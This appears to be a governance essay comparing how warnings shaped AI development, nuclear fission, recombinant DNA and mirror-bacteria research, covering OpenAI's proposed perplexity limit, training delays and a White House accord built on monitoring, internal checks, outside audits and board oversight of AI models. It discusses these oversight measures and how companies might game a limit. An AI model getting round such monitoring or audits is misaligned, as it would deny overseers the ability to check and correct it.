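
The statement singled out the company that had promoted its caution the most. If critics are hardest on companies that promise to be careful, other companies may decide not to promise anything, which would weaken the race to the top. But such criticism can also push a company to keep its promises. Anthropic announced its six-week delay twelve days after the statement, though there is no direct evidence that the statement prompted it.

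### OpenAI's offer

Amodei's September essay calling for pacing tested whether his rivals would follow a cautious leader or take advantage of his caution. Altman and Musk both responded favourably at first, according to Karpf. A few days before the essay, Fortune reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considered racing towards recursive self-improvement risky and favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules.

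On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) published the *perplexity* of OpenAI's models after pretraining in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. AI companies usually guard this information closely. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is roughly the number of equally likely options the model chooses between at each step, so a lower figure is better. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, and a value of 0.7 corresponds to about two options.

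In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code.

Pachocki wanted companies to use this measure to set what he called "common limits". Under his proposal, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), developers would promise not to go below a certain perplexity, perhaps combined with other measurements, until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone might be a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects powerful new abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70.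 The trend would cross that range in about seven weeks at the recent pace, compared with almost eleven months at the pace of 2022 to 2025.

Zarkesh calls the publication a "true olive branch", because OpenAI had no assurance that its competitors would do the same. Amodei's example also seems to have had some influence, since Pachocki linked to his September essay and presented the figures as a basis for future pacing. In Armstrong's model, however, telling rivals how close the race is makes it more dangerous. A competitor who sees OpenAI's results improving seven times as fast as before might well decide to hurry. The disclosure will probably help only if the companies then agree on a limit.

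The measure also faces practical objections. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do. If one model splits a passage into 100 tokens and another into 130, and both predict the whole passage equally well, the second will have a lower average error per token. Anthropic would therefore look closer to any fixed limit than it was. Companies could correct for this by measuring per character, but they would also have to agree on what text to use.

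A limit on perplexity would not restrict what companies do after pretraining, either. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared openly available reasoning models with similar perplexity after pretraining. Their scores still improved about half as fast as those of the best open models overall (confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because companies would put more effort into later stages of training.

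Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could cheat, for example by training a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would raise its perplexity without making it much less useful or dangerous. They conclude that a limit would be good but other ways of pacing would be better.

Amodei gave the proposal one sentence in a 4,033-word essay, applauding the publication as a step towards a yardstick for capabilities, according to 新智元's *顶尖工程师闪辞，痛批Anthropic又当又立！满嘴AI安全，满脑子却不能输* (2026). IT之家 reports that Zarkesh found this dismissive and took it as an example of the attitude he was describing. This is weak evidence, because the essay was mainly about legislation, and Amodei had both a sound reason and a selfish one to be unenthusiastic about a measure that made Anthropic look worse than it was. Zarkesh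 concedes that OpenAI may have chosen a measure that suits OpenAI, and that even Anthropic might find it hard to separate fair objections from competitive ones.

### What the companies have agreed

The main agreement so far came out of the White House. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, Brockman, signed an accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

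1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

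The accord supports Amodei's view that safety practices can spread. He had committed Anthropic to outside evaluators just over two weeks earlier, and five other companies had since accepted some form of independent check. However, an auditor who visits occasionally is a weaker check than one with an employee's access, and the accord contains no provision for companies to slow down.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
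|---|---|
| Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | Six companies have agreed, voluntarily |
| Regular meetings on safety standards | The same six companies have agreed |
| Delays to new training | Anthropic and OpenAI have each announced their own |
| A common limit based on perplexity | OpenAI has proposed it; the companies have not agreed on a figure or a test |
| Legal limits on the pace of AI development | Amodei has proposed them; Congress has not passed any |

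The two delays are the closest the companies have come to slowing down together. OpenAI announced its own a few hours after Anthropic, instead of using the six weeks to catch up. A few hours is hardly enough time to rethink a training schedule, so OpenAI had probably been considering a delay already or knew that Anthropic's was coming. But neither company has committed to waiting for the other, and Google, Meta and xAI could still use the time to gain on them both.

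## Why the cases came out differently

Anthropic and OpenAI each risk falling behind rivals if they delay a training run. The biologists of 1974 risked much less, because scientists everywhere put off the same experiments at the same time. Differences like this may explain why similar warnings had different results. Five conditions seem most likely to matter: who controls the funding, whether rivals can proceed alone, whether useful results come early, whether the warning is about particular experiments or a whole technology, and what people fear most.

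| | Molecular nanotechnology | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function research | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the money? | Mostly the US government | The NIH, then also investors | Mostly governments | Rich donors, then large companies and investors |
| Can rivals proceed alone? | Yes, but few have tried | Yes | Yes, if they do not need US funding | Yes |
| Do useful results come early? | No | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
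| What is the warning about? | A whole technology | Particular experiments | Particular experiments | A whole technology |
| Which fear dominates? | An accident, at least in public | An accident | A natural pandemic; for critics, an accident | A rival |
| What happened? | Very little work for decades | A short pause, then fast growth | Repeated stops and restarts | Fast growth |

Until companies entered the field, the NIH could stop gene splicing by refusing to fund it, and it can still stop many virologists' work the same way. Nobody had that power over AI, because founders could ask another billionaire if one turned them down.

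If one AI company stops, its rivals can carry on without it, and they are close behind. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They work at the institute Yudkowsky founded and want a worldwide halt, so a low figure suits their argument, but their estimate is close to the gap Epoch AI found in cybersecurity. In nanotechnology, other countries were free to try to build an assembler but showed little interest.

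Gene splicing and neural networks both had early uses, but a molecular assembler may be of very little use until someone finishes it. Virologists still disagree about whether their riskiest experiments have helped anyone prepare for a pandemic.

Berg's letter asked biologists to hold off on specific experiments, so they could comply and continue their other work. Drexler and the AI founders warned about what a whole technology might do, and they weren't asking people to give it up.

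The entries on fear involve the most judgement. Drexler worried about hostile states as well as accidents, but the public mostly heard about grey goo. Many AI founders also fear losing control of the machines, but the table lists a rival as their fear because distrust of someone else led to the founding of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Five possible explanations

The table suggests several explanations, each of which fits at least two of the cases:

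1. Fear of a rival makes people build faster, while fear of an accident makes them stop.
2. A warning stops work only if it is about particular experiments, because people can then comply without giving up their field.
3. Early results protect a field, because sponsors do not want to lose something that already works.
4. A field is easy to stop if one funder pays for most of it.
5. Restraint fails when rivals can carry on alone.

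Laboratories everywhere could have carried on splicing genes in 1974 but did not, which counts against the idea that rivals undermine restraint. The other explanations look plausible, but they were bound to, because they were drawn from the same four cases. A fairer test would use different cases.

### Szilard and nuclear fission

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began worrying about atomic bombs in 1933, before anyone knew how to make one. He had realised that if a neutron could make an atom release two neutrons, and those could do the same to other atoms, the chain reaction would release enormous energy. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret.

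In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, heard that scientists had split the uranium atom. He wanted physicists to keep further results from Germany and suggested this to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen and taking precautions.

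In March, experiments in New York and Paris showed that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published this, but nobody had published how many neutrons were released, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible. Szilard and his friends cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange results privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, a laboratory in Washington promised to cooperate, and Fermi reluctantly held back his own paper.

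The French rejected Szilard's plan in early April. They thought a bomb was many years away, and they doubted that every laboratory would keep such a pact. They also thought they might have trouble raising money for nuclear power if others published first. A mistaken press release had given them the impression that the main result was already public in America. On 22 April they reported that each split atom released three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments. Weart thinks the plan had come "within an inch of success".

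The same fear of a German bomb led Szilard to try to speed up American research. Later in 1939 he wrote a letter to President Roosevelt for Albert Einstein to sign, which encouraged the United States to start work on a bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). The government set up a committee, and at its first meeting an official offered $6,000 for graphite, according to TheArticle's *How the Allies got the bomb first*. The money had still not come by the spring of 1940. Szilard had campaigned harder for secrecy than any other physicist, but The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* reports that he then drafted another letter for Einstein, warning the White House that Szilard would publish a paper on how a chain reaction could work unless the money arrived. This threat soon got him the funding.

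The effect of the letter to Roosevelt is easily exaggerated. Weart describes the committee as all but inactive. In an interview published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, a member of the French team gave the British government much of the credit for influencing the American government.

Szilard had more success with secrecy in 1940. Fermi and a colleague had found that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, which made graphite a good material for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the measurement, but eventually kept it secret at a senior colleague's request. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption incorrectly and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

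In June, as France was falling, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee circulated sensitive papers privately and planned to publish them eventually with their original dates, so that authors would not lose credit. Within a few weeks it controlled everything American physicists published on the subject, with no help from the government. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that Grace, who also studied Szilard's efforts, found that he had at best limited or ambiguous success.

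### Mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but living things use almost entirely one form. A mirror bacterium would have all its molecules reversed, and nobody has made one. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," said John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026). The foundation awarded $4 million that year to a group that hoped to make mirror cells, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026). Funders in China and Europe also supported work on mirror biology.

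Glass later noticed that the meeting had included no immunologists. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised the alarm. He had begun studying such risks in 2019 with money from Open Philanthropy. In February 2022 he described his worries to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Neither Relman nor the experts he consulted could find one. By early 2024 a larger group, including Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant, was trying to disprove the danger.

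In December 2024 Adamala, Agashe and colleagues published the group's warning, *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*. It explains that immune systems and the natural enemies of bacteria recognise their targets largely by molecular shape, so a mirror bacterium might escape both, spread through many ecosystems and kill a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. The group asked funders and governments not to allow research aimed at making a mirror bacterium, even one with built-in safeguards. It also wanted to stop anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins.

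The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria recommended no new limits on making individual mirror molecules, some of which could become long-lasting drugs. Mirror bacteria might be a convenient way to manufacture these molecules, but chemists can make them by other means. The scientists, several of whom had hoped to create mirror bacteria one day, were therefore giving up an exciting project but little practical benefit.

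They do not believe that anyone is now trying to make a mirror bacterium. Ireland reports that earlier projects had been scaled back or abandoned, but does not say how many ended because of the warning.

Funders differed in how firmly they responded. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy said they would not fund work leading to mirror organisms. The main British research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse. The US policy of July 2026 went further and included mirror organisms in its ban on federal support.

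A UNESCO committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium, but no binding one exists. GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, reported in July that an American non-profit and a Chinese arms control association had jointly declared that such organisms should never be created. Some of the scientists who issued the original warning argue in Think Global Health that "scientific self-restraint is not enough" and want governments to make lasting policy.

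Researchers still disagree about where to stop. Adamala would draw the line at a mirror ribosome, the mirror version of the machine that builds a cell's proteins, because she thinks the remaining steps to a living cell would be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, thinks mirror ribosomes could produce useful medicines and that mirror organisms are far beyond current science. Andy Ellington of the University of Texas doubts the danger and puts it at about "position 382" on his list of threats to humanity.

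Meanwhile, work on the parts of a mirror bacterium continues. According to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned in March 2026 that laboratories had already made enzymes that copy mirror genetic material, and that further progress could make mirror life cheaper to create. If this research continues at the same pace, the date when somebody could make a mirror bacterium may hardly change. So far, the original warning has mainly led to redirection, a change in what people are trying to do.

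### Which explanations survive

Of the possible explanations, the difference between fearing a rival and fearing an accident holds up best. Szilard's fear of a German atomic bomb led to an American programme, whereas the mirror biologists feared an accident and stopped their work. Szilard also tried to slow the Germans down, so fear of a rival speeds work on one's own side and may slow it on the other.

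The fear also has to be believable. Drexler's comparison with unilateral disarmament started no large programme. By the end of 1939, several laboratories had measured the neutrons from uranium and Germany had its own fission experts, while Drexler had no comparable experiment to point to. But this condition comes from these same cases, so they cannot confirm it.

There is little reason to race to build mirror bacteria, because dangerous ones would threaten their makers too. That could change if governments began to treat mirror life as a weapon. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* advises the United States to work with China, because an agreement only among allies might provoke the competition it was meant to avoid.

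Naming particular experiments helps but is not enough. Berg's committee, the flu researchers of 2012 and the mirror biologists all said exactly what they wanted to stop. Szilard's requests in 1939 and 1940 were also specific, but his colleagues agreed to lasting secrecy only once Germany was conquering its neighbours. Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, wrote that six months earlier he would have opposed Breit's plan.

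A field can apparently survive a warning without early results if fear gives funders another reason to pay. Nobody had a practical use for fission in 1940, but governments still paid for the research, and OpenAI's first donors paid long before it had a product. The lack of early results may still make a project easier to abandon, as it did with mirror bacteria.

A field can be restrained without a single funder. Mirror biology had funders on three continents, and Breit's committee controlled publication through journal editors. A field with a single funder may either slow down or speed up, since the US government could stop flu experiments and could also pay for an atomic bomb.

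Restraint can hold even when rivals are able to carry on alone, and what they would gain by continuing seems to matter more than whether they can. Joliot's group did refuse to withhold its results partly because it expected others to publish. But many laboratories could pursue mirror bacteria, and none is known to be doing so. In 1940, American scientists kept their work secret because German scientists were carrying on alone.

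Giving up mirror bacteria did not test the biologists' restraint much, though, because experts think that making one would take another 10 to 30 years. Berg's colleagues, by contrast, gave up experiments that some laboratories were already planning.

### Why six cases are not enough

Even if each of the five conditions had only two possible values, there would be 32 combinations. A complete theory would predict whether a technology advances or stalls under each one. Six cases can settle at most six of those predictions, and each of the remaining 26 or more could go either way. At least 2²⁶ theories, or about 67 million, therefore fit every case. Most of them are absurd, but ruling them out requires evidence beyond the six cases.

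Sensible theories can be just as hard to tell apart. For example, one person might think technologies advance despite warnings if useful results come early, while another might think they advance if private investors pay for them.

| Case | Early results? | Private investors? | Did it advance quickly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Molecular nanotechnology | No | Hardly any | No |
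| Gain-of-function research | Disputed | Hardly any | No |
| Mirror bacteria | No | No | No |
| Nuclear fission | No | No | Yes |

If the disputed entry counts as a no, both theories fit five cases and fail on fission. But one suggests slowing a technology by acting before the first product appears, and the other by persuading investors to stay away. Distinguishing between them would require a technology that had early results but no private investors, or the reverse. Such cases may be rare, because early results attract investors.

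The selection of cases is also biased toward work that went ahead. People who abandon an idea after a warning often leave few records, whereas a successful technology produces companies and archives and attracts historians. Suppose 40 groups warn about their own work and half of them give it up. If historians study 15 of the 20 groups that continue but only 2 of the 20 that stop, the work will have gone ahead in 88 percent of the known cases, compared with 50 percent of all cases.

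Ornes notes that chemists at Purdue University briefly pointed out the dangers of mirror life in 1992. That warning could easily have been forgotten if biologists had never taken up the idea, and nobody would know whether it had deterred anyone from pursuing it. The four main cases all became famous, so they can't show whether forgotten warnings had that effect.

Finally, the cases are not independent. Altman described his planned laboratory as a "Manhattan Project for AI". Open Philanthropy funded both OpenAI and Esvelt's research on biological risks. George Church, who was in Gilbert's laboratory during the dispute in Cambridge, signed the warning about mirror life. A 2025 conference called the Spirit of Asilomar urged scientists not to create mirror life. If the mirror biologists stopped partly because they admired what Berg and his colleagues had done, the two cases provide less evidence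 than two independent decisions would.
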